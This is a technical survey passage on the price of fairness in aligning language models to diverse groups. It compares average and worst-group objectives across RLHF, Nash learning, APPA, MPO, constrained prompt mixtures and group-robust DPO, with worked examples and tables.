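The price of fairness compares two policies, and the one with the best average satisfaction is hard to find even with unlimited data, because preference comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1.25, for example, means that the method achieves 80 percent of the best average.

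In their model, a user picks the better of two responses with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k × g))

where k is the sharpness and g is the gap in utility, which is at most 1. With k = 5, a gap of 0.02 makes the user pick the better response 52.5 percent of the time, and a gap of 1 makes it 99.3 percent. The second gap is fifty times as large, but it moves the choice only about twenty times as far from a coin flip. Many people with faint preferences can therefore outweigh a few with strong ones, even when the few have more at stake in total.

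Suppose 4.8 percent of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.02. With k = 5, the two groups' preferences cancel when pooled, and every response, including A, wins half of its comparisons with any other. The pooled choices therefore don't distinguish A from the rest, although its average utility is 0.048, about two and a half times the 0.019 of any other response. If there are many responses, no method can do much better from these choices than picking one at random.

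Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove their lower bound on worst-case distortion with one comparison per user. The bound of about half the sharpness is an approximation for large k, and its exact value is

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

The table shows this value and the most that standard RLHF can lose without a KL limit. Their bound on that loss is the square of this expression.

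| Sharpness k | How often users pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Share of the best average lost | Upper bound for RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 7.6% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 23.8% | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 60.5% | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 80.0% | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the unavoidable minimum exactly. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of using a single reward. Each policy answers the prompt, and the one whose answer more users prefer tends to win. The goal is to find a policy that no other permitted policy can beat on average.

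The guarantee holds because the Nash policy must win at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the best average. The probability of winning a comparison never rises faster than k/4 per unit of utility, and from 0 to 1 it rises at an average rate of 1/(1 + exp(−k)) − 1/2. The Nash policy's average can therefore be lower than the best average by at most a factor equal to the ratio of these two rates, which is the expression above. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to each group separately when the model has access to each user's group.

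Collecting more data from each person can remove much of the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that one anonymous comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing views. An egalitarian objective would treat these populations very differently. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how preferences are distributed, and a developer could then optimize any welfare measure. The time annotators take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

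### Is RLHF a fair baseline?

Gölz and colleagues use an example with three responses, A, B and C, to show why RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially under a KL limit. Almost all users value C at 1, A at 1/k and B at 0, while a tiny minority values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly every comparison in the data involves C, but the reference model almost never produces C, so the KL limit effectively rules it out and leaves the developer with A and B.

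With k = 10 and a minority of 0.02 percent, A has an average utility of 0.1 and B only 0.0002. But the reward model learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C. Users who love C reject both A and B nearly every time, so the 0.02 percent of users who choose B over C are enough to give B a higher win rate than A. RLHF then favours B and achieves about one five-hundredth of the available average utility. With k = 5 and a minority of 3 percent, the available average is only 6.5 times what RLHF achieves.

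Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses annotators compare and the responses the reference model gives. They analyze a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference model. Across a representative range of KL strengths, distortion is proportional to k × B, apart from logarithmic factors. Without any mismatch, it is at most proportional to k, which is the best possible rate. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users disagree.

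The two results are compatible. Both assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model. Gölz and colleagues consider the worst possible mismatch between the reference model and the source of the compared responses, and leave open how RLHF performs with a KL limit and no mismatch. Oko and colleagues analyse that case, with clipping added. A developer avoids the mismatch by sampling responses from the reference model and then asking people to compare them. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments with opposite tastes probably had a mismatch, because a larger model wrote the candidate responses with the groups' preferences in its prompt.

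Even in the favourable case, RLHF is a risky baseline for measuring the price of fairness. With k = 2, any method that sees one comparison per user can lose up to 23.8 percent of the best average satisfaction. This loss is more than twice the largest possible price of fairness for two equally weighted groups with the same maximum satisfaction. Both figures are worst cases, and the loss in a given experiment may be far smaller.

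The errors in the two policies combine as follows:

1 − measured price = (1 − true price) × D / S

Here D is the baseline's distortion in that experiment, and S is the average under the exact maximin policy divided by the average under the trained one. If the measured price is −2 percent and D is 1.25, the true price is 18.4 percent if training found the exact maximin policy, so that S is 1, but 2.1 percent if S is 1.2. In the film-review test with a 20 percent minority, S was about 1.38 for MaxMin-RLHF and 1.12 for SharedRep-RLHF, so corrections of this size are realistic.

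Experiments that measure satisfaction by win rates have a related problem at the testing stage, because a win rate also records who prefers an answer but not how strongly. Gölz and colleagues make this point about leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. When choices are sharp, the top-ranked model may give users roughly k times less average utility than another model on the list.

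### The lowest of several noisy scores

The worst-group gain depends on the lowest group score, and the lowest of several noisy scores is on average below the true minimum. Suppose a maximin policy has a true win rate of 58 percent in each of two groups, each estimated from 50 prompts with a standard error of about 7 points. Usually at least one estimate will be too low, and the minimum will then be too low as well. If the errors are independent, the lower estimate averages 54.1 percent. With ten such groups, the lowest would average 47.3 percent, which would wrongly suggest that some group prefers the baseline.

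The bias almost disappears when one group is clearly worst off. Suppose the average policy has true win rates of 70 and 50 percent. The second group nearly always gets the lower estimate, so the minimum averages 49.9 percent. The more equal the maximin policy makes the groups, the more the bias understates its lowest score. Switching to the maximin policy truly improves the worst-group win rate by 8 points, but the experimenter will measure a gain of only 4.2 on average. The averages themselves have no such bias, so the estimated price stays close to the true 3.3 percent, and the experiment makes fairness look less worthwhile than it is.

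Researchers who choose the group in advance avoid this bias. The original MaxMin-RLHF paper does this by reporting the win rate of a named minority.

Selecting among training runs has the opposite effect and inflates the worst-group score. Suppose an experimenter trains the maximin policy 20 times, every run has true win rates of 58 percent, and the errors are again independent. The highest minimum among the 20 runs averages about 64.5 percent, so reporting that run makes the worst-group gain appear to be 14.6 points instead of 8. Choosing the run on one set of prompts and reporting its scores on another removes this inflation but not the downward bias in the minimum.

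### Comparing a gain with chance

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) measures both effects in prompt optimization, where an algorithm searches for a better instruction for a fixed language model. It uses classification tasks with known correct labels, so the numbers don't carry over directly to preference training. But researchers report gains in the same way. They test many candidates and report how much the best one raises the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group.

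The tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on three benchmarks. In CivilComments, the model had to identify toxic comments, and the groups were eight identities mentioned in the comments. In MultiNLI, it had to spot contradictions between sentences from ten genres. The third benchmark covered toxic comments in six languages. Marchenko and Somov compared each prompt with the original by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

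They then calculated a chance baseline, the average gain the best prompt would show if no prompt were truly better than the original. They drew 4,000 random resamples of the test examples, recalculated every prompt's gain in each, and subtracted the gain originally observed for that prompt, which left only the random variation. The chance baseline is the average, across resamples, of the largest remaining value.

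| Benchmark | Prompts compared | Best worst-group gain | Chance baseline | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 5.0 points |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 equally good prompts would gain on average by chance. This is partly because it was uncertain which group was worst. The group with the lowest observed score remained the lowest in fewer than half of the resamples.

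The multilingual benchmark shows how the minimum can also hide an improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by a statistically significant 6.1 points. German fell by an amount within the noise and became the new minimum, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not significant. In general, the worst-group gain cannot exceed the gain of the group that started out worst, and it is smaller whenever another group becomes the lowest. Reporting both gains would show whether an intervention failed to help the initial worst group or helped it enough that another group became the lowest.

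Dividing the test data into more groups makes real gains harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov kept the same MultiNLI examples and predictions but assigned the examples to random groups. They found 17 significant gains among 22 optimized prompts when they treated the whole test set as one group, and none when they split it into ten random groups. The average size of the effects had not changed, but each group had a tenth of the examples, which made its score about three times as uncertain. A developer who finds no significant worst-group gain across many groups may therefore have too few test prompts per group.

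Gains that pass these tests may still be specific to one model. On Gemma, four optimized prompts significantly improved accuracy for the group that had started with the lowest accuracy. Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, two models with similar overall accuracy, and none of the four gains held on either model. Two of the prompts significantly reduced the same group's accuracy on at least one of the new models. Choosing prompts that had scored well by chance would explain why the gains disappeared, but not the significant losses, so the optimization had probably fitted these prompts to Gemma's particular errors.

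The average score is much easier to measure than the worst-group score. On all three benchmarks, the chance baseline for the worst-group score was about three times the baseline for accuracy on the whole test set. An experiment large enough to estimate the price of fairness may therefore be too small to show how much the worst-off group gains.

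## Objectives between the average and the minimum

Measuring the price of fairness directly would require training one policy on the average of the group scores and another on the lowest, with everything else unchanged. Two papers from one team at the University of California, Irvine, come closest to this: *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025) and *APPA* (April 2026). In both, each group keeps its preference data to itself and sends a central server only its scores for the model's answers. The server combines the scores into one reward and uses it to train the policy with PPO. Only the rule for combining the scores changes between runs.

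### Four rules on one survey

The 2025 experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. Each country in the surveys is a group, but the paper doesn't report how many there are. A small separate model predicts how each country's respondents would divide among the options, and a country's score measures how well the language model's answer matches that prediction. The groups are real populations, but nobody in them judged the model's answers.

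In the ranking task, the model lists the options from most to least popular and earns credit for each one it puts in the right position. With four options, the first position is worth 0.4, the second 0.3, the third 0.2 and the last 0.1. The team calls this a Borda score, but it is not the Borda count that pooled reward models follow.

| Rule for combining the countries' scores | Average score | Lowest country's score |
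|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The minimum rule lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.53, a price of fairness of 8.6 percent, and also lowered worst-group satisfaction by 0.03. A true maximin policy has the highest minimum of any permitted policy, so training on the minimum did not find one. Training on the average did not find the highest average either, since the adaptive rule reached 0.61. Relative to 0.61, the price of fairness is 13.1 percent.

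The maximum rule rewards the model only for its score with the best-served country on each question, yet it beat the minimum rule on both measures. When the team trained on two other ranking scores, the maximum rule had the highest average Borda score of the four rules and the highest or joint-highest minimum. The paper gives no margins of error, but differences of this size may be mostly chance, because it is hard to see why ignoring badly served countries would help them.

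Two other results from the paper are hard to use. Its text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its table lists 0.61 as the average and 0.45 as the minimum. In a second task, the model predicted the percentage of people choosing each option. The team trained on six scores, two of them distances, for which lower is better. The smallest distance belongs to the best-served country, and the paper doesn't say whether the team reversed the sign.

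### Three models and two surveys

*APPA* repeats the comparison with three small models and corrects the distance scores so that higher is always better. It adds OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions with groups defined by religion, income, party and similar traits. The paper again does not give the total number of groups, though its charts show eight countries and eight US groups.

The table shows eleven of the twelve comparisons. Each cell gives the average score and then the lowest group's score, both on held-out questions. The last two columns compare the minimum rule with the average rule.

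| Task and groups | Model | Minimum rule | Average rule | APPA | Price | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 | 0.6% | −0.004 |
| Percentages, countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 | 0.0% | −0.001 |
| Percentages, countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 | −11.6% | 0.080 |
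| Percentages, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.872 / 0.842 | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| Percentages, US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 | 0.3% | −0.013 |
| Ranking, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 | −1.3% | 0.061 |
| Ranking, countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 | 14.3% | 0.014 |
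| Ranking, countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 | −1.4% | 0.056 |
| Ranking, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 | 3.5% | 0.003 |
| Ranking, US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 | 8.6% | 0.024 |
| Ranking, US groups | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 | −0.9% | 0.027 |

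The median price is 0.2 percent, but the range runs from −11.6 to 14.3 percent, and both extremes come from training runs that lowered the score they were supposed to raise. Training Qwen3-0.6B on the average lowered its average on the countries' percentages from 0.730 before PPO to 0.726. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the minimum lowered its minimum on the countries' ranking task from 0.450 to 0.431, and its average from 0.461 to 0.451.

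APPA's adaptive rule doesn't aim for the highest average, but it has a higher average than the average rule in ten of the eleven rows, so the average rule is a poor stand-in for the best achievable average. It is fairer to compare, in each row, the model with the highest average and the model with the highest minimum. In eight rows, the APPA-trained model has both, so there is no trade-off. In the other three, which are the rankings for US groups, the model with the highest minimum has an average 2.9 to 13.0 percent below the best, and its minimum is only 0.006 to 0.009 higher, a gain that could easily be noise.

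In the twelfth comparison, which used Qwen3-0.6B on the US groups' percentages, the minimum rule had a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). The team suggests that the model was too small to respond to the adaptive weights.

The percentage losses are also low partly because untrained Gemma-2-2B already scores 0.682 on the countries' percentages. The loss of 0.005 in the first row is 0.6 percent of the average rule's score, but 3 percent of the gain from training on the average. The paper's largest reported improvement, 28 percent for the worst-off group, also depends on the baseline. In the first ranking row, that group's score rises from 0.359 under the average rule to 0.461 under APPA, which is 6 percent above the untrained model's 0.434.

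### How APPA weights the groups

APPA keeps a running record of each group's satisfaction. After every training step, the new record is 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the group's latest average score. A group with record h then gets a weight proportional to

exp(−h / 0.1)

and the weights add up to one. If two groups have records of 0.7 and 0.8, the first gets 73 percent of the weight. No group's weight ever falls to zero.

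The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the average of exp(weight × score) over the groups. With many groups, every weight is small and the reward is close to a weighted average of the scores. The groups whose scores have been low so far then have the most influence on training, and their influence shrinks as they catch up.

One can work out where such a process settles. Weights of this form are the rates at which the following quantity rises with each group's average satisfaction R₁, …, Rₙ:

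−T × log { [exp(−R₁/T) + … + exp(−Rₙ/T)] / n }

with T = 0.1. This is a soft minimum. It approaches the ordinary average when T is large and the lowest satisfaction when T is close to zero. APPA therefore pursues, approximately, an objective between the two.

APPA's server returns to the plain average when a fairness index reaches 0.99. The index equals 1 when all groups give an answer the same score and falls as their scores spread out. On the countries' percentages, the index ended above 0.999, so training finished on the average objective.

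The index, which the team also presents as a result, is weak evidence. For the countries' percentages, the paper lists nine pairs of index values for the minimum and average rules, and in six of them the average rule's value is exactly 0.0300 lower. Separately trained models are unlikely to produce such a regular gap. The index also measures equality, which a model can achieve by serving everyone equally badly.

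### Why training on the minimum can stall

*APPA* attributes the minimum rule's poor results to its discarding every score but the lowest at each step. Once the lowest-scoring group improves, another becomes the lowest, and the next update may undo part of the last one. With small enough steps, these alternating updates would settle at the maximin policy, as in the two-response example, but a real training run takes a limited number of fairly large and noisy steps.

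Discarding scores also makes the training signal noisier. If ten groups' scores have independent errors of equal size, their average has about a third of the error of a single score. The lowest score is less reliable than one picked at random, because it is often the lowest only by chance. Improvements that please every group, such as a better grasp of the task, are therefore harder to learn from the minimum than from the average. This explanation fits the results in the table, but the paper doesn't test it directly.

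The 2025 paper's minimum rule also differs from the maximin objective, a problem that more training would not solve. The rule sets the reward for each answer to the lowest score any country gives it, while the maximin objective takes each group's average over all answers and then finds the lowest average. *APPA* also combines scores one answer at a time. MaxMin-RLHF is closer to the maximin objective because it picks its target group by average scores over a batch of prompts.

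The difference matters even in the two-response example. Response A is worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, so its lowest score is 0.5. Response B is worth 0 and 1, so its lowest score is 0. A policy trained on these minimums always gives A, as the average policy does, so the second group gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.667. Scoring each response by its minimum gives B no value because it leaves out the possibility that a group does badly on one answer and well on the next.

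In the surveys, the rule protects whichever country is the outlier on each question, even if the model serves that country well overall. The reported minimum is instead the lowest country's average over all questions. So even leaving aside the failed runs, the prices of fairness in the table are not quite those of the maximin objective.

### Combining separately trained policies

In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) avoid joint training. They divided a dataset of rated dialogues into three equal parts, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and trained a separate copy of Qwen 2.5-7B on each part with DPO. MPO then combines the three policies as a weighted product and searches for the adverse weights. The search needs only samples from the reference model and the probabilities each policy assigns to them.

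The method also cancels the arbitrary constants in the rewards by subtracting from each reward the best score a policy could reach on that reward alone, with the KL penalty included. An objective's penalized score is then zero under its own best policy and negative under any other. Maximizing the lowest score therefore minimizes the largest alignment gap. A developer who adopts this zero point no longer has to compare reward levels from different models, but has chosen to define fairness as equal gaps.

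Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the three models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the original model. Each average below is the mean of the three win rates.

| KL penalty | Method | Average win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | Reward Soups | 53.5% | 44.8% |
| β = 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 50.7% | 44.6% |
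| β = 0.1 | MPO | 51.2% | 46.3% |
| β = 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| β = 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| β = 0.5 | MPO | 55.0% | 53.1% |

Relative to Reward Soups, MPO has a price of 4.4 percent under the weaker penalty and raises the lowest win rate by 1.5 points. Under the stronger penalty, its price is −6.1 percent and the gain is 3.1 points. The negative price shows again that the baseline was not the best average. Reward Soups averages parameters, which is only a rough substitute for training on an averaged reward. MPO's own formula with three equal weights gives the average policy without further training. That policy would have been a strict baseline, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

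MaxMin-RLHF had a lower minimum than Reward Soups under both penalties. It used different reward models and a different training algorithm, so the comparison is a poor test of the maximin objective itself. The result does add to the evidence that reinforcement learning on a minimum often fails to maximize it.

None of these comparisons used a model with more than about 7 billion parameters or had members of the groups judge the trained models' answers. The comparisons suggest that the price of fairness is often small, but they mainly show that training errors of several percent can hide it.

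### A weighted mix of the two objectives

A developer doesn't have to choose between the extremes. Ramesh and colleagues, whose concern about average performance opened this discussion, propose to minimize

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × highest group loss

where χ is a number between 0 and 1. The average can use any weights. Setting χ to 0 gives the average objective and setting it to 1 gives the worst-group objective.

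In the game against an opponent who chooses the weights, the opponent controls only a share χ of the total weight. The developer fixes the other 1 − χ in advance. If the developer weights two groups equally and χ = 0.2, each group's weight is at least 40 percent.

Ramesh and colleagues apply the formula to DPO losses. Applied to satisfaction instead, it sets a maximum exchange rate between the average and the minimum. The policy that is best for the mixed objective must score at least as well on it as the average policy does. Therefore (1 − χ) times the loss in average satisfaction cannot exceed χ times the worst-group gain, or

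loss in average ≤ χ / (1 − χ) × worst-group gain

With χ = 0.5, the average falls by at most one point for every point that the worst-off group gains. In an earlier example, moving from the average policy to the maximin policy lowered average satisfaction by 0.35 and raised the minimum by only 0.1. That move would increase the mixed objective only if χ were above about 0.78.

Without a KL penalty, a small change in χ can move the optimum of the mixed objective all the way from the average policy to the maximin policy. In the two-response example, each point of worst-group gain lowers the average by half a point, and this rate is constant between the two policies. The optimal policy therefore always gives A when χ is below one third, and it is the maximin policy when χ is above one third. A developer who raised χ from 0.3 to 0.4 would incur the full price of fairness in one step.

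A penalty makes this change gradual. With β = 0.1, the share of A falls from 92 percent at χ = 0 to 85 percent at χ = 0.1, 73 percent at χ = 0.2, and two thirds at about χ = 0.24. Raising χ further has no effect. The useful range of χ therefore depends on the groups and the penalty, and a developer would have to train several models to find it.

### A floor on average quality

A developer can firmly limit the loss in average satisfaction by maximizing the lowest satisfaction while keeping the average within, say, 5 percent of its best value. In the two-response example, the resulting policy gives response A 85 percent of the time. The average is then 0.7125, exactly 5 percent below the best value of 0.75, and the lowest satisfaction is 0.575.

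Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, used such a floor to choose system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They wrote 60 medical and 60 consumer-finance questions in 24 ways each, varying features such as the language and how much the person seemed to know about the subject. They tested 55 candidate prompts on each of five language models, and another model scored the answers on completeness, actionability and dilution of information.

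Each prompt has 72 scores, one for each combination of the three measures and 24 phrasings. Xu and colleagues assigned a probability to each prompt and looked for the mixture that made the worst of the 72 scores as good as possible while keeping the mean no more than 0.5 percent worse than with the best single prompt. Both requirements are linear in the probabilities, so a standard linear program finds the exact optimum without retraining any model.

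They chose the mixtures on 20 questions from each field and tested them on the other 40. The figures below are averages over the five models, and lower scores are better.

| System prompt | Medical, mean | Medical, worst | Finance, mean | Finance, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.433 | 2.736 | 1.814 | 2.255 |
| Single prompt with the best mean | 2.099 | 2.397 | 1.605 | 2.010 |
| Mixture with the best worst score, no floor | 2.118 | 2.382 | 1.629 | 1.959 |
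| Mixture with the best worst score, 0.5% floor | 2.100 | 2.383 | 1.598 | 1.951 |

Without the floor, the mixture made the mean 0.9 percent worse on the medical questions and 1.5 percent worse on the financial ones. The floor removed these losses, and the worst scores stayed almost the same. At least here, the last part of the loss in the mean had not brought any gain in the worst scores that held up on new questions.

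The paper's main result is a 13.7 percent improvement in the worst score over using no system prompt. Choosing the prompt with the best mean achieves 96 percent of that improvement on the medical questions and 81 percent on the financial ones. This is expected when groups have little to disagree about, and people who phrase a question differently all want a complete and usable answer. If groups had opposed tastes, optimizing for the worst score would probably add more, but a tight floor might then prevent most of that added gain.

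A floor that holds on one set of questions may not hold on another. In two of the ten combinations of model and field, the mean on the test questions was more than 0.5 percent worse than with the best single prompt (1.2 and 1.6 percent). Learned rewards have no meaningful zero, so the developer can state the floor in reward units or as a share of the improvement over the reference model.

### A ceiling on the worst group's error

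The precedent for these compromises comes from work on classifiers. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) uses a relaxed objective that minimizes the overall error rate while keeping every group's error at or below a chosen ceiling γ. At the lowest feasible γ, the classifier is as fair as possible in the maximin sense. As γ rises, the overall error falls until the ceiling no longer constrains the classifier.

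Diana and colleagues' algorithm is another game between a learner and a regulator. Each group starts with its population share as its weight. In every round, the learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error. The regulator then adds to a group's weight if its error is above γ, and reduces any added weight if its error is below γ. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all the rounds. They prove that this classifier can get arbitrarily close to the best possible solution, provided the learner finds the best model in each round.

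Diana and colleagues ran one test on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years. They limited the rate of false alarms, since these might send someone to prison by mistake. The classifier with the lowest overall error had a false-alarm rate of about 37 percent in its worst group. Lowering the ceiling on that rate from 5 percent to zero raised the overall error from 39 to 44 percent. These figures come from the data used to train the classifier, so they don't show how well the trade-off would carry over to other data.

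The ceiling can also break ties. Suppose the two-response example had a third group whose satisfaction is 0.4 whatever the model does. The minimum is then 0.4 for any policy that gives A at least 40 percent of the time, so the maximin objective does not distinguish between these policies. Training might stop at 40 percent, where the equal-weight average is 0.533. Always giving A has the same minimum and an average of 0.633. An experimenter who stopped at 40 percent would report a price of fairness of 15.8 percent, all of it avoidable. Choosing the policy with the highest average among those with the best minimum avoids this loss.

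Diana and colleagues also show why equality is a poor substitute for a high minimum. On COMPAS, the minimax classifier's worst group had an error of about 32.5 percent. An algorithm that forced the groups' errors to be equal left every group worse off, with an error of 38 to 39 percent. A measure of equality such as APPA's index would still have ranked that outcome first.

### How much each step costs

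Operations researchers have a standard family of objectives between the extremes. An α-fair choice maximizes the sum of

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

over the parties' utilities u, with log u in its place when α is 1. At α = 0 this is the total. Proportional fairness is the case α = 1, and as α grows the choice approaches max-min fairness. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues characterize how the trade-off between efficiency and fairness changes as one moves through such a family, and derive advice for managers on selecting a member of it.

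Under the conditions of the 2011 theorem, the price for n parties is at most 1 minus the lowest value of

[x^(1 + 1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1 + 1/α) + (n − x)x]

for x between 1 and n. The reasoning is the same as for the max-min bound, except that a party's cost is now proportional to u^(−α) at the chosen point. The formula reproduces both 2011 bounds, the proportional one at α = 1 and the max-min one as α grows without limit.

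| Number of parties | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 46.8% | 56.3% | 66.9% |

The worst-case bound on the price of fairness is thus fairly high even for a mild preference for fairness. With ten parties, the bound at α = 0.5 is already half the maximum price of max-min fairness. The bound does not describe typical cases, and in the two-response example the price is zero for every α up to 1.

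For language models, the soft minimum has an advantage over α-fairness. Adding the same constant to every group's reward doesn't change which policy has the highest soft minimum, but it can change which policy α-fairness selects. Adding constants that differ between groups can change the selected policy under either objective.

All these objectives select policies from the same range in the two-response example, without a KL penalty:

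| Objective | Share of A | Average | Lowest satisfaction | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average; mixed with χ below 1/3; α-fair up to α = 1 | 100% | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0% |
| Average at most 5% below the best | 85% | 0.713 | 0.575 | 5.0% |
| α-fair with α = 2 | 82.8% | 0.707 | 0.586 | 5.7% |
| Every group at 0.6 or more | 80% | 0.700 | 0.600 | 6.7% |
| Soft minimum with T = 0.1 | 71.3% | 0.678 | 0.644 | 9.6% |
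| Maximin; mixed with χ above 1/3 | 66.7% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 11.1% |

Each 0.01 reduction in average satisfaction raises the worst-off group's satisfaction by 0.02, from the first step to the last. This constant rate is the least favourable pattern possible for a compromise, because a developer can always use the maximin policy in a share s of conversations and the average-maximising policy in the rest. This mixture incurs exactly a share s of the full loss in average satisfaction and achieves at least a share s of the worst-off group's full gain. The best intermediate policy does at least as well as the mixture, so the early steps never lose more average satisfaction per unit of gain than the later ones.

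Intermediate objectives often reduce average satisfaction much less than maximin does. Suppose there is also a response C, worth 0.85 to the first group and 0.62 to the second. Always giving A still maximizes the average, at 0.75, with a minimum of 0.5. The maximin policy now mixes C and B, which gives each group 0.691 and lowers the average by 7.9 percent. Always giving C has an average of 0.735 and a minimum of 0.62, so it achieves 63 percent of maximin's gain for the worst-off group while lowering the average by 2 percent.

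## When the model knows which group it is answering

The objectives in the previous section all choose one distribution of responses for everybody. A model that is given the user's group has less need to compromise. Brodkey and colleagues give a simple example with two groups of equal size and two possible responses. One response gives the first group a satisfaction of 1 and the second group 0, and the other does the reverse. A policy that ignores the group has an average satisfaction of 0.5 however it mixes the two responses. A policy that gives each group its preferred response raises both average and worst-group satisfaction to 1.

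The price of fairness misses this improvement. It is zero for the shared policies and zero again once the policy can see the group.

In the two-response example from earlier sections, knowing the group does change the price. Response A is worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, and B is worth 0 and 1. The shared maximin policy has an average of 0.667 and a price of 11.1 percent. A group-aware policy gives A to the first group and B to the second, so both groups have a satisfaction of 1 and the price is zero. Compared with this policy, the shared maximin policy has a 33.3 percent lower average. The shared average policy's is already 25 percent lower, so most of the loss comes from giving both groups the same answers, and the rest from choosing maximin.

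With a shared policy, giving the first group more of A also gives the second group more of A. When the policy can depend on the group, the developer can set each group's satisfaction separately. The policy that gives every group its maximum has both the highest average, under any weights, and the highest minimum. The choice of policy also no longer depends on the zero point of each group's reward.

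This assumes that training can improve the answers for one group without affecting the others. In practice, all the groups share one network's parameters and limited capacity. Some groups also supply less data than others, and training steps used for one group are not available for another. A worst-group objective can still make a difference here by changing how training and capacity are divided among the groups, even though they no longer have to agree on one answer.

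### How group-robust DPO works

Ramesh and colleagues designed group-robust DPO for this setting. They call it GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method with the same abbreviation.

The method starts by adding the group to the prompt, as a number or a short description. Two groups can therefore ask the same question and get different answers. Each group g has its own DPO loss, which is the average over its comparisons of

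−log σ(β × h)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and h measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The loss is 0.693 before training, when h is zero, and it falls as the policy learns to favour the preferred responses. The objective is to minimise the highest group loss.

As with the maximin objective, this amounts to a game against an opponent who picks the group weights, and training alternates between the two players. Each step has four parts:

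1. Draw a comparison from the pooled data. A group with N_g of the N comparisons comes up with probability N_g/N.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where the loss is the current policy's loss on this comparison and η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take an ordinary DPO step on the comparison, multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

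The factor N/N_g compensates for how rarely a small group is sampled. Suppose two groups supply 80 and 20 percent of the data, both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the sampled comparison comes from the small group and has a loss of 0.6, that group's weight is multiplied by exp(0.1 × 0.6 × 5), or 1.35, and becomes 0.57 after rescaling. The DPO step is then 2.9 times its ordinary size. If the comparison comes from the large group and has a loss of 0.4, that group's weight rises only to 0.51, and the DPO step is 0.64 times its ordinary size.

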